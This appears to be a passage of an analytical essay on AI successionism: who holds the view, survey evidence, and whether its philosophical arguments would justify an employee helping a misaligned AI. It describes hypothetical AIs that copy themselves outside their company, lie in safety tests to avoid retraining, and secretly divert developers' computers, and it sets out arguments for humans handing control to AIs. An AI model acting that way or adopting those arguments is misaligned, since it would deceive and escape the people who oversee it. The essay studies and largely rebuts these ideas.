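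In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander asks which AI futures Page would accept. He contrasts one in which AIs have recognisable hopes, make art and remember their human forebears fondly with one in which an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander bets that even Page would back humanity against a fleet of advanced aliens coming to kill us. This is only a guess, since Page hasn't explained himself, but the remarks Tegmark heard fit the first future much better than the second. Page's wish to let digital minds be free is also little evidence of his views on collaboration. He ran Google at the time, so he was talking about what people with authority over AI should do, and he did not suggest that their employees should defy them.

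### Guillaume Verdon and "Beff Jezos"

Verdon is a physicist who once worked at Google and later founded Extropic, which designs computer chips for AI. In 2022, using the name Beff Jezos, he helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. The name is a joke about Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon.

That July, Verdon and a pseudonymous co-author published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which said the movement had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis for intelligence and life. The notes also described Jezos as a post-humanist who thought consciousness would have to move into something non-biological to reach the stars. Page had made much the same argument to Musk, if Tegmark remembers correctly.

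A blunter sentence often turns up in discussions of e/acc: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Alexander quotes it from a Business Insider article, which attributes it to a website promoting the movement. It could easily be miscredited to Verdon, the movement's best-known voice. The sentence goes further than having no allegiance to biology, because someone who holds only that view could still want human minds to live on inside computers.

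Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Verdon, who then began to explain the movement under his own name. He told Forbes that the movement's goal was to increase the scope and scale of civilisation, measured by the energy it produces and uses. He also said that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has to engineer it to be viral. Later that month, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the anonymous account had given him room to explore ideas, and he talked about people merging with AI.

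These explanations sound friendlier than the notes, but they aren't retractions. Verdon's goal could be met even if no humans survived, because a civilisation of machines could use far more energy than ours. His remark about virality is a reason to discount the most provocative phrasing, but he may have been exaggerating a view he holds.

It is hard to know whether to trust Verdon more when he wrote under his pen name or when he spoke under his own. An anonymous writer may be franker because he risks little by admitting to an unpopular belief, but he also risks little by making things up, and his readers reward him for being outrageous. By the time Verdon spoke under his own name, he had a company to run, which gave him a motive to sound reasonable. It is safest to rely on what he maintained under both names, that intelligence and civilisation should grow and need not remain biological. He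 has been much less clear about whether that future must include humans.

### Peter Thiel's hesitation

In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, for his podcast *Interesting Times*. In an exchange that spread widely in clips, Douthat suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel seemed about to answer, then hesitated. Douthat remarked on the hesitation, and then on how long it was.

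The conversation before the clip makes Thiel's response less strange. Douthat had just brought up people in AI who hope to create a successor species or merge their minds with machines, and asked Thiel whether this was fantasy, hype or something to worry about. In that context, it is ambiguous what it means for the human race to "endure". If everyone alive today became immortal by replacing their bodies, some people would say that the human race had endured and others that it had ended.

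Thiel gave roughly this excuse, saying, "There's so many questions implicit in this." Douthat then asked more simply whether the human race should survive, and Thiel answered, "Yes." He added that he would also like people to solve their problems radically. He described the transhumanist ideal of turning the natural body into an immortal one, and complained that it doesn't go far enough, because Christians want to transform the soul as well.

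Thiel's answer puts him closer to the posthuman camp that Torres describes than to the AI successionists. Torres objects to both camps, but the clip is poor evidence that Thiel wants machines to replace humanity. Elsewhere in the interview, Thiel compared AI's likely impact to that of the internet in the late 1990s, which falls well short of replacing humanity.

Thiel's pause still needs explaining, because most people would have said yes at once and added qualifications afterwards. He is well known for questioning the terms of a question, and he often stumbles while thinking aloud. He may also have been unsure how to answer. We can't tell which from a few seconds of silence, and the answer that followed deserves more weight.

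### Testing whether someone means it

These cases suggest five things to check before treating a remark as someone's real view.

A first-hand record matters most, because a listener can unintentionally make a remark sound more extreme when retelling it. Repetition over several years suggests that the speaker means it, since a person may argue once, late at night after drinks, for a view they don't hold. Giving up a job or a large sum of money for the belief is stronger evidence still. The speaker's conduct, and their response when challenged to explain the belief, can also help show whether they hold it.

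| Test | Page | Verdon | Thiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand record | None; the best source is an eyewitness's paraphrase | Yes, at first under a pen name | Yes, a full interview |
| Repetition over years | Accounts from 2013 or 2015 only | From 2022, in milder words later | Against death since at least 2009; no similar record in favour of AI succession |
| Accepted cost | None clear | Little while he was anonymous | Millions of dollars for research on ageing |
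| Conduct | Google bought DeepMind, for which it had commercial reasons | He designs AI chips, for which he has commercial reasons | Fits a wish to live much longer |
| Response to challenge | Held his ground at the party; silent since | Softened his tone without retracting | Said that humanity should survive |

By these tests, Verdon is the most likely of the three to hold something close to successionism, because he wrote it down and kept the main idea after his identity became public. Page may hold a stronger version, but the evidence is second-hand and about a decade old. Judging by his record, Thiel sincerely holds a different belief. In a 2009 essay he rejected the idea that every individual must die, and he was already funding research on ageing.

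Conduct is a limited guide to people's motives. Thiel's venture capital firm was DeepMind's first major investor, Musk put in $5 million so that he could monitor its work, and Google then bought the whole company. Someone who knew only about these investments would conclude that all three wanted the same thing. Work on AI is evidence of successionism only if it makes little sense for someone who merely wants to get rich, cure diseases or keep an eye on a rival.

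The test most relevant to collaboration is whether someone has taken personal risks for the belief. An employee who helped a misaligned AI would risk her career and perhaps prison, and none of these men has accepted a comparable risk for the sake of AI succession. They may still be sincere, since nobody has asked them to, but their remarks can't show how much they would give up for the belief.

### Why a joke can still matter

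Someone who makes a remark ironically may still mean it, because a joke is a low-risk way to test an unpopular opinion. Suppose an engineer tells his colleagues over lunch that humans are just the installation disc for something better. He can say he was kidding if they look appalled, but if they laugh and agree, he may say it more seriously next time. Later, even he might struggle to say when he began to believe it.

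A joke can also spread a view that its author never held. People repeat a slogan because it is funny or annoys their opponents, and it reaches readers who know nothing about its author, some of whom will take it literally. Verdon's sincerity matters for predicting what he would do, but a Jezos post he meant as a provocation could still persuade an insider at an AI company.

The opposite mistake is to treat every joke as a sincere belief. Most people who laugh at a line about obsolete humans have no intention of replacing humanity, and counting them as successionists would badly exaggerate the movement's size. People at the party in Napa took the same words very differently. According to Metz and colleagues, many of the guests seemed stunned, if amused, and went to bed thinking they had heard one more esoteric Silicon Valley debate, while Musk was still talking about it in court more than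 ten years later.

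## How common are these views among people who build AI?

Nobody knows how many AI researchers are successionists, because nobody seems to have published a survey asking them whether it would be acceptable, or good, for AI to replace humanity. The available evidence comes from surveys on related questions and the impressions of a few people who spend time with AI researchers. Most of those who have encountered full successionism describe it as a minority view. The higher estimates are for milder views, such as handoverism.

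### What surveys have asked

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is the closest thing to a direct survey of these views. It surveyed about 500 AI researchers about AI systems that could have subjective experiences. Groups of about 250 said whether developers should actively try to build such systems, try to avoid building them or never build them, and whether governments should ban them. These questions don't directly measure support for succession, because someone may want conscious AIs to exist without wanting them to replace humanity.

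Other surveys have been much larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. But such predictions don't show which outcomes the researchers would welcome.

UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that the existential threat is not the main worry for most of them. Researchers might leave extinction out because they think it impossible, have more pressing worries or, in a few cases, wouldn't mind it. Distinguishing these reasons would require a follow-up question.

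Several surveys have asked how fast AI should develop. Tech Brew (2025) reports one in which 29% of researchers wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible and about 40% did not. The share who are successionists could be higher or lower than 29%. Many of those who want fast development may simply want new medicines sooner, and some successionists might prefer to go slowly because they care what kind of AI inherits the Earth.

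The same problem affects a survey that received some attention in November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This was probably the online survey that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October, which questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of them wanted to slow development. If the two reports concern the same survey, more than a tenth must have wanted to stop it. Even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the share of the whole field that favours slowing or stopping could be below half.

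About 49% of the Cybernews respondents expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, and nearly 10% expected it to be extremely negative. A successionist could sincerely give either answer. He might think that AI will be terrible for humanity but wonderful for the universe, and the question asked only about humanity. We also can't learn much about succession from the employees' statement covered by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, since wanting the means to slow AI down is compatible with any view of who should eventually be in charge.

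### What people have heard

David A. Price wrote the October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay in which Sutton compared AIs to children. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him as saying he was used to two camps in AI, optimists who thought alignment would be no problem and doomers who wanted a time-out. He discovered another when somebody reposted Sutton on X. In extracts reproduced by Slashdot, Price calls it "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. He included people who would be untroubled if AIs pushed humanity aside, whether or not they hoped for it. Because his sample was whoever he noticed and could persuade to talk, it is reasonable evidence that the view exists but a poor measure of how common it is.

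Price asked Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, how common the idea is. Lanier said that such sentiments were a staple of conversation when AI researchers met at dinners and parties. In the version he described, it is unjust to favour people over AI, and humans should get out of the way. He had also heard at conferences that having children makes people too committed to the human species. But he said that "the number of people who hold that belief is small". Both statements can be true, because a few enthusiasts can bring up the subject often, and their listeners may enjoy the argument without accepting it.

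In September 2025 Sigal Samuel of Vox attended an invitation-only symposium on the "worthy successor", which Daniel Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel, who had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, reported that the audience included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. The audience applauded loudly when Faggella suggested that humanity might not be the best carrier of consciousness. Samuel concluded that successionism is "not a fringe view".

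The event shows that some people at leading AI companies are interested in succession, but not what share of their colleagues are, because Faggella chose the topic and the guests. Attendees also didn't necessarily agree with the idea. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella, the idea's leading promoter, jokingly told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If that is even roughly right, successionists are scarce outside Faggella's events.

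Claims about the movement's growth can seem better supported than they are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that ideas in favour of letting AIs succeed humanity have "gradually gained momentum" in recent years, but it cites Samuel for this and adds no new evidence.

The journalist Jasmine Sun, who conducts hour-long, off-the-record interviews with people at the leading AI companies, has probably discussed these views with more AI researchers than Price or Samuel has. On a podcast with Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026, she described some people as "successionist-lite", meaning that they either don't care whether humans stay in control or would prefer that AIs took over. One man at a conference workshop told her he was worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Another said he was far more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years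 than in what would happen to humans next year.

These remarks came from casual conversations with prominent people in the wider AI world, so we can't tell from them what share of Sun's interviewees agreed. She doubts that the view is common within the AI companies. Her opinion is some evidence, because she finds the view alarming and has no obvious reason to play it down. She could easily have got a rough percentage by asking all her interviewees a standard question about succession. She did ask them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all of them had no idea.

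The only percentage in circulation comes from Ruxandra Teslo. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. The 30 to 40% figure is easy to misuse because it describes people who work on preventing AI disasters and mostly don't build the leading models. The estimate also appears to include people who are merely resigned to AI rule, like the AI developer she talked to. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her essay.

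Teslo does not think successionism is "popular or common", and she says most people want humanity to survive. Citing her figure as the share of technologists who would welcome humanity's replacement therefore attributes to her the opposite of what she reports.

Dean Ball makes the broadest claim. In "The Silent Consensus", the essay on OpenAI's website, he writes that the end of human primacy is the most common vision he finds of how institutions will work in the future. According to The Harvard Salient, in the lecture behind the essay he attributed this consensus to many people in Silicon Valley and to regulators. As a senior employee of OpenAI, Ball must meet many people who think about the subject. But his consensus includes both benign and bleak futures. He also says that people usually whisper this vision or leave it unsaid, which makes it nearly impossible to count how many hold it,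 since an engineer who never mentions humanity's future may or may not share it.

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that "a large fraction" of people involved in AI development are utilitarians or lean heavily that way, and warns that they might risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs. Utilitarians want to maximise total wellbeing, so some of them could reach that conclusion, but only if they also believed that AIs can feel pleasure, that AIs would produce much more of it than humans could, and that the gain was worth the risk to us. A count of utilitarians would therefore include many people who reject succession.

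| Observer | People observed | View counted | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | AI leaders and researchers he came across | Untroubled if AI pushes humanity aside | "Niche" |
| Lanier | Researchers at conferences, dinners and parties | Humans should get out of the way | Small number, often discussed |
| Samuel | Guests at Faggella's symposium | AI is humanity's rightful heir | "Not a fringe view" |
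| Sun | Company researchers and prominent AI figures | Indifferent to human control, or against it | Probably not common in the companies |
| Teslo | People she met in San Francisco | Human extinction is acceptable or welcome | Not common |
| Teslo, via Parekh | AI safety community outside the companies | Some version of handoverism | 30–40% |
| Ball | Technology industry and regulators | Human primacy will end | The most common vision he finds |

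The estimates disagree less than they seem to, because the highest ones are for handover or for the end of human primacy, while Price, Lanier, Sun and Teslo all describe something close to successionism and think it uncommon. These four opinions are not fully independent, since Lanier's comes from Price's essay and AI researchers are a small community. Still, critics of an idea are usually more tempted to exaggerate its following than to understate it. A reasonable guess is that a few per cent of AI researchers are successionists, though the evidence also fits a share below 1% or as high as 10%.

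Private conversations may understate or overstate how common these views are. Samuel says that successionists know their view is taboo, so some probably keep quiet about it. But Sun reports that "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley and that people gain standing by sounding disruptive, so some engineers might express less concern for humanity than they feel.

### Kulveit's explanation

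Even if successionism is uncommon now, it may spread, for a reason Jan Kulveit gives in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Most people who make AI more capable know the argument that we might lose control of machines much more intelligent than ourselves. They also want to think of themselves as good. Holding both thoughts while doing this work is uncomfortable, and Kulveit thinks that sadness about becoming obsolete and a wish to be on the winning side make it worse. A belief that relieves the discomfort can spread whether or not it is true. Successionism would relieve it very well, because an engineer who accepts it can believe that she is a hero, that history is on her side and that the future will be good.

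Kulveit lists older ideas that people can recombine into successionist beliefs, including disgust at human cruelty, the campaigns against racism and speciesism, and faith in progress. He also thinks AIs may help spread these beliefs. Some chatbot personas claim to be conscious and form bonds with their users, who may become convinced that AIs deserve moral consideration.

Instead of adopting successionism, an uneasy engineer can feel better by telling herself that the good guys should build powerful AI first, that she must stay close to the work to make it safer, or that the risk is low. Kulveit thinks successionism is less common than these responses, which agrees with what Price and Sun report.

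Kulveit's most testable claim is that the pressure grows as artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) comes nearer, and is stronger for people socially closer to those developing it. Researchers could put the same questions every year to staff who train the most powerful models, staff who sell them, and academics in unrelated parts of the field. If successionism were most common among the people who train the models, that would fit his hypothesis, but also the simpler explanation that successionists apply for those jobs. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to question new recruits before they start work and again a few years later, to see whether some had changed their minds, as Kulveit's explanation requires.

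Researchers would also need to measure the discomfort. If Kulveit is right, uneasy people should be more likely to adopt successionism and should feel better afterwards. One commenter on his post doubts that the unease exists, and suggests that most successionists assume technology makes things better and never seriously consider the downside. A low overall number of successionists would be only weak evidence against Kulveit, because uneasy engineers might have adopted a different comforting belief. The evidence against him would be stronger if people close to the work were no more likely than anyone else to hold any of these beliefs.

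Even if the tests supported Kulveit, successionists could still be right, because having a motive for a belief does not make it false. A man who believes his children are clever because he loves them may be right. Another commenter objected that one could write much the same post about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom, and he accepted that several examples would have been better than one. He had said at the start of the post that he was setting aside whether successionist claims are true, and he gave his reasons for rejecting them in an appendix.

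His hypothesis weakens one argument for successionism, which is that brilliant people who understand the technology hold this view. If they hold it mainly because it lets them enjoy their work, their agreement is poor evidence that it is true.

### Questions for a useful survey

A survey of published researchers would miss many engineers and security staff, who may never write a paper but could do a lot to help or stop an AI. A better survey would sample employees of the leading AI companies and record their jobs. It would also have to be large. If 2% of the field were successionists, a random sample of 103 would contain about two of them on average, and there would be roughly a one-in-eight chance that it contained none. Careless answers can also distort the results when the true rate is this low. If 3% of the other respondents ticked "yes" as a joke or without reading the question, most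 of the "yes" answers would come from people who aren't successionists.

The questions should keep prediction, approval and action apart:

1. How likely is it that AIs will replace humans as the ruling or only intelligent beings?
2. Would that be acceptable if most people agreed to it? What if they did not?
3. Would a world of AIs without humans be better than a world with both? Does your answer depend on whether the AIs are conscious?
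4. Does anybody have a duty to bring such a world about?
5. Should humans let AIs govern if the AIs shared our values and governed better than we do?
6. Suppose your employer was about to delete a model that you thought deserved to inherit the world. Would you accept the decision, object to your managers, resign, tell the press or help somebody copy the model?
7. Suppose you saw that model copying itself to an outside computer. Would you report it? Would your answer change if you knew that it had lied to its developers?

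The fifth question distinguishes handoverists from successionists. Only the last two questions concern willingness to act. The final part of the seventh is the most useful for predicting collaboration, because it is about an AI that has already deceived the people responsible for it.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a similar survey for a different purpose. Earlier surveys have found that many researchers worry about safety, and this one would ask under what circumstances they would act on that worry. Researchers would then make a conditional pledge, publicly declaring that they are willing to make a personal sacrifice to slow the work down. Such a pledge is stronger evidence than an opinion, but nobody could use one to measure employees' willingness to help an AI escape.

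Even an anonymous question about helping a misaligned AI is awkward, since an honest "yes" could get someone fired if it leaked. One remedy is to have each respondent roll a die in private. Anyone who rolls a one answers "yes", anyone who rolls a six answers "no", and everyone else tells the truth. No single "yes" is then incriminating, but the researchers can still estimate how many people would help. Among 1,000 people, about 167 should answer "yes" because they rolled a one. If 2% of respondents would help, the truthful answers should add about 13 more.

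Chance in the dice rolls can easily shift the total by a dozen, so a survey of 1,000 people could not distinguish 2% from zero. Measuring such a rare willingness this way would take many thousands of respondents, and the leading companies may not have enough staff who would take part. Asking people what they think their colleagues would do is much easier, but the answers would partly measure how much they trust one another.

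## Do successionist arguments give a reason to help a misaligned AI?

Suppose a security engineer believes that AI ought to inherit the Earth. One night she notices that a model is copying itself to a computer outside the company, against its developers' wishes. Her belief doesn't by itself give her a reason to let it continue, because it concerns what should happen to humanity in the long run, and she has to decide about one AI in the next few minutes. To conclude that she should help this AI now, she would have to add four premises:

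1. This AI has the traits that would make its succession a good thing.
2. Her help would make a good succession more likely.
3. What she would have to do is permissible.
4. Acting now is better than waiting.

She could accept some of these four premises and reject others. For example, she might be certain that the model is conscious and wise but still think it wrong to lie to her colleagues on its behalf. If she gave each premise a 50% chance of being true, independent of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 6%.

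Successionists rely mainly on five arguments, and none of them establishes all four premises.

### AI lives could contain more value

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), makes an unusually careful case for replacing humanity. In outline, he argues that:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds with any morally important feature of natural ones, including consciousness, and without the vices that afflict humans.
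2. We should make the lives of later generations much better whenever this costs us fairly little, even if our choice changes who will exist.
3. Well-designed artificial beings could live much better lives than humans do, and use fewer resources.
4. So, once we can make such beings, we should bring about humanity's extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller defends the second step by analogy with climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by warming the planet, even though many of the people who suffered would never have been born under a different policy. The policy wouldn't make those people worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being. Shiller sees no good reason why we should have to avoid choosing a worse future but be free to ignore a better one.

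He also thinks it would probably be easier to start from scratch than to improve humans, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of land and food. He responds to people who value humans for the sake of diversity by arguing that artificial beings could vary more than we do, and that we could keep a token number of humans.

One can resist the argument by denying that more well-being could make up for the loss of humanity. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and they consider a successor only for a case where something like an incurable virus has brought us close to extinction. Shiller accepts that sceptics may treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

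Even if Shiller is right, his argument gives little support to collaborating with a misaligned AI. He says it doesn't justify forcing the change on living people. He imagines people raising artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation being smaller than the last, and his principle applies only if the sacrifice required of us is fairly small. An AI takeover would probably be violent or at least involuntary. He also says replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do, but doesn't call it a duty.

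A misaligned AI's traits fit Shiller's argument even less well. The beings he describes live well because their makers chose to make them caring, wise and emotionally stable. The makers of a misaligned AI tried to choose its goals and failed. The AI might be happy and kind by luck, but he gives no reason to expect that.

Philosophers also disagree about which traits the engineer should look for. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes how an AI might come to matter more than a human. If moral standing depends on pleasure and pain, an AI capable of far more happiness than a human might have greater standing. If it depends on rationality, an AI with far better reasoning might too. An AI that reasoned brilliantly but felt nothing could therefore rank above humans on the second theory and have no standing on the first.

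### AIs are our offspring

Another argument is that advanced AIs are humanity's children. Parents should want their children to flourish and shouldn't cling to power over them once they have grown up, so we should want AIs to flourish and, in time, let them take over.

The philosopher John Danaher makes a similar comparison in *Why we should create artificial offspring* but draws a more modest conclusion. He argues that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. One could accept this as a reason to create artificial beings that resemble us in some ways without wanting to put them in charge.

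Even if AIs are humanity's children, we have no duty to help one do harm. A mother who learns that her grown-up son is planning a robbery has no duty to help him, and if he is likely to hurt somebody, she ought to stop him. Some mothers would still hide him from the police, and many of us would forgive them. Parental love doesn't usually depend on merit, so this argument may be the most likely of the five to move somebody to help an AI regardless of what it is like. An engineer who has spent two years training a model might feel something similar. However, her company will have trained many other models, and if they are all humanity's children, kinship is no reason to favour the one that is trying to escape. She also has obligations to human children, who would have to live with the consequences.

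Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the comparison in a 2018 post, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He thought one could just as accurately compare AIs to the corporations we create. To him, an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some strange kind of profit was as realistic as the optimists' picture of AIs doing so while making their own strange art.

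### Replacement is inevitable

Sutton's argument that power will inevitably pass to more intelligent AIs supports only a prediction. It would bear on what we should do only if we added the premise that we should help, or at least not resist, whatever is inevitable. That premise doesn't follow from the prediction. Everyone alive today will die, but that gives doctors no reason to hasten their patients' deaths.

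The claim that AI succession is inevitable weakens the case for helping a particular AI. If AIs will take over whatever anyone does, the engineer's help can't affect whether it happens, and nothing is lost by waiting. She could affect only which AI takes over, when, and how humans fare in the meantime, and these are all reasons to be choosy about which AI she helps. If succession instead depends on people like her ignoring security alerts, it isn't inevitable.

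The argument changes if human extinction is unavoidable. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor if our extinction were nearly inevitable, but rejects choosing one because it would be better than our descendants. This is reasonable, since most people would prefer to leave something behind. But the engineer would need good evidence that humanity was doomed, and an AI seeking her help would be a poor source of that evidence.

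### The universe favours growing intelligence

In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an interview with John Koetsier, Daniel Faggella says that humanity "bubbled up" from fish with legs and, before that, from much simpler things. Our experience is far richer than an amino acid's, and he thinks we should hope that intelligence will rise as far again beyond us. In outline, his argument is that life has grown more complex and intelligent over billions of years, that this growth has made experience richer and more valuable, and that AI can continue it, so we should want AI to go beyond us.

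The trend alone proves little, because evolution has also produced tapeworms and most living things are still microbes. Faggella's point about richer experience is more persuasive, but it is another version of the argument that AI lives could contain more value, and it works only if the AI has experiences.

Some people avoid that condition by valuing complexity for its own sake. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, objects that every exact definition of complexity has absurd implications. Kolmogorov complexity, for instance, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Random noise scores highest, because no program can describe it more briefly than by listing it. If we valued entropy instead, the ideal universe would be a thin cloud of gas. The essay suggests that "intelligence" seems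 to escape this problem only because nobody can define it mathematically.

One commenter on the essay agreed about these measures but replied that successionists needn't maximise anything. Someone might get to know a compassionate and poetic AI and prefer it to biological children as his descendant. The commenter asked why a person who expects to hold that opinion in fifty years, without being tricked into it, shouldn't adopt it now. This is a clever challenge to waiting, but the future opinion would be about an AI he knew well, so expecting to hold it doesn't give him a reason to favour an AI he doesn't know.

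Spending a century studying possible successors would also be a short delay on a cosmic scale, less than a hundred-millionth of the universe's age of about 13.8 billion years. Choosing badly could do far more harm than waiting, since an AI with narrow goals might take over and prevent anything more interesting from ever developing.

### Is it speciesist to prefer humans?

The charge of speciesism can also be turned into an argument for succession:

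1. It is wrong to give a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.
2. Some AIs have, or will have, interests like ours.
3. People who want humans to stay in charge have no better reason than that humans are human.
4. So it is wrong to insist that humans stay in charge.

The third premise is the weakest. Peter Singer's objection to speciesism rests on the principle that we should give equal consideration to equal interests. The interests of eight billion humans count under that principle, so opposing a takeover because it would kill or subjugate them is consistent with it.

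Scott Alexander gives a similar answer on Astral Codex Ten, in discussing an alien fleet that he thinks even Larry Page would fight. He asks whether it would have been racist for a Native American not to want English colonists to wipe out his people. Alexander thinks basic rights to life, liberty and property settle the question, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to impose it by force. His defence of humanity applies equally to any other peaceful species, so even someone who thinks speciesism is always wrong can accept it.

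The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans as such. In "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, he argued that the universe has no point of view from which we are important or unimportant. Human beings matter to us, and he thought we don't need to justify this to anyone else. "She's a human being" can therefore be a reason to help somebody without further support. He thought racism was different, because racists usually feel obliged to offer further reasons, such as that their victims are stupid or dishonest, and those reasons are false.

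Williams also imagined an alien visit, but his aliens are benevolent, fair-minded and much better informed than we are, and they conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought the only question left at that point would be whose side you are on.

Singer replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubt look like treason. He said he would side with whoever was doing the right thing. He thought it far-fetched that a wise and fair judge would find no alternative to removing humanity, but accepted that if this happened, we should not let loyalty to our species decide the matter.

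Singer seems right that loyalty has limits. If humans were torturing gentle, harmless visitors, it would be hard to admire someone for helping the torturers because they were human. Williams explains why most people can side with humanity without apologising for it, but he has little to offer a successionist who doesn't feel that loyalty. The disagreement matters less for the engineer than it seems, though. Singer would abandon humanity only on the word of a fair-minded and well-informed judge, and only if there were no alternative. An AI that has been deceiving its developers is very unlikely to be such a judge, and the engineer has alternatives, such as reporting the alert.

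### What would make a successor worthy?

Most of these arguments support succession by only some AIs, and several writers have tried to say which. Faggella usually says that a worthy successor would be conscious and would have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He uses "potentia" for the whole range of powers by which life keeps itself going, and he wants that range to keep expanding. He doesn't welcome every successor, and part of his conversation with Robert Wright (2026), in *AI After Us*, was about succession scenarios to avoid.

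Faggella's two traits would rule out an AI that felt nothing, but they don't include kindness. An AI could be conscious, endlessly inventive and cruel, so someone who relied on these traits alone might help an AI that treated humans terribly.

Alexander cares about whether AI successors are conscious, but he also hopes they will be many distinct individuals rather than a hive mind, and that they will be interested in art, science and philosophy. He suspects that an AI optimised strictly for one goal could lack some of these traits, since human music, for example, may be a by-product of other features of our brains. He expects making a successor we could be proud of to take the same kind of work as making an AI we could trust with humanity's future.

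Christiano set a more exact standard, calling an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth at least 90. He guessed, very tentatively, that misaligned AIs pursuing their own goals might recover about a quarter of the value we would lose by failing at alignment. That would be worth 25 on the same scale, well short of 90, although he thought further reflection might move his guess to zero or above 90%.

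He had two reasons for thinking some misaligned AIs would qualify. One was the golden rule. If aligning AI proves very hard, our position may resemble that of people deciding whether to help an alien civilisation, and we would want aliens to be generous to us. The other, which he admitted was "completely insane", involved simulating the evolution of a civilisation and letting it out into the real world. A civilisation that did this would first test whether the simulated people would do the same for others. If every generous civilisation followed the policy, each would give up its own world and gain another, and none would have to risk extinction while trying to align an AI.

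This scheme would not help a model that was trying to escape, because the simulated people would get control only after extensive tests of their character, and an escaping AI is avoiding its developers' tests.

Christiano also gave several reasons for caution. He strongly preferred to build aligned AI even if we knew how to make a misaligned one that was probably good, because aligned AI would let us take our time and change our minds. He worried that people would confuse whether an AI deserves kind treatment with whether we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. He also expected that companies would be able to make AIs that were very good at attracting sympathy, so that anyone who doubted a charming but worthless AI would look like a moral monster.

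*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* responds that many people assume misaligned AIs would have little value because they imagine something that only wants to make paperclips, when real ones might be much less alien. This is a fair criticism, but it concerns misaligned AIs in general. Even if most of them would make decent successors, the engineer would have to judge this particular one, and all she knows so far is that it is disobeying its developers.

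Conditional successionists such as Faggella therefore have good reason to support research that lets developers choose and check an AI's traits, because without it they would have to leave the choice of successor to luck. Successionists who oppose aligning AI at all, because they think it is wrong to impose our values on our moral superiors, set no such conditions. They may see an escape as an AI freeing itself. Their principle might support leaving an AI alone, but it doesn't support helping one take control, since it is hard to see why an AI may impose its values on eight billion people if a company may not impose its values on that AI.

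### Three misaligned AIs

Imagine three AIs each ask the engineer for help. The first is not conscious and wants only to store as many copies of a railway timetable as possible, so it would eventually turn the whole planet into storage. The second is conscious and suffers when its developers retrain it, so it has lied in safety tests to avoid more retraining. The third is kind and wants people to thrive. Its developers told it to write advertisements, but it has secretly been using their computers to design malaria drugs.

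| What the engineer believes | Timetable AI | Sentient deceiver | Benevolent disobeyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lives could contain more value | No reason to help | Reason to protect it, not to put it in charge | Some reason, if it is conscious |
| AIs are our offspring | Perhaps, if she helped to build it | Some reason to protect it | Some reason to protect it |
| Succession is inevitable | None | None | None |
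| Preferring humans is speciesist | None, as it has no interests | Equal concern for its suffering | Equal concern, if it is conscious |
| Growing intelligence is good in itself | Some reason, unless it would stop the growth | The same | The same |
| Aligning AIs is wrong | Perhaps a reason to leave it alone | A stronger reason to leave it alone | A stronger reason to leave it alone |

Almost no successionist would have reason to help the timetable AI if they understood what it was. The AI would be worse than an empty Earth if it spread through the galaxy and destroyed other forms of life. Someone who admires raw intelligence might support it, but only if its intelligence kept growing after it had all the storage it needed.

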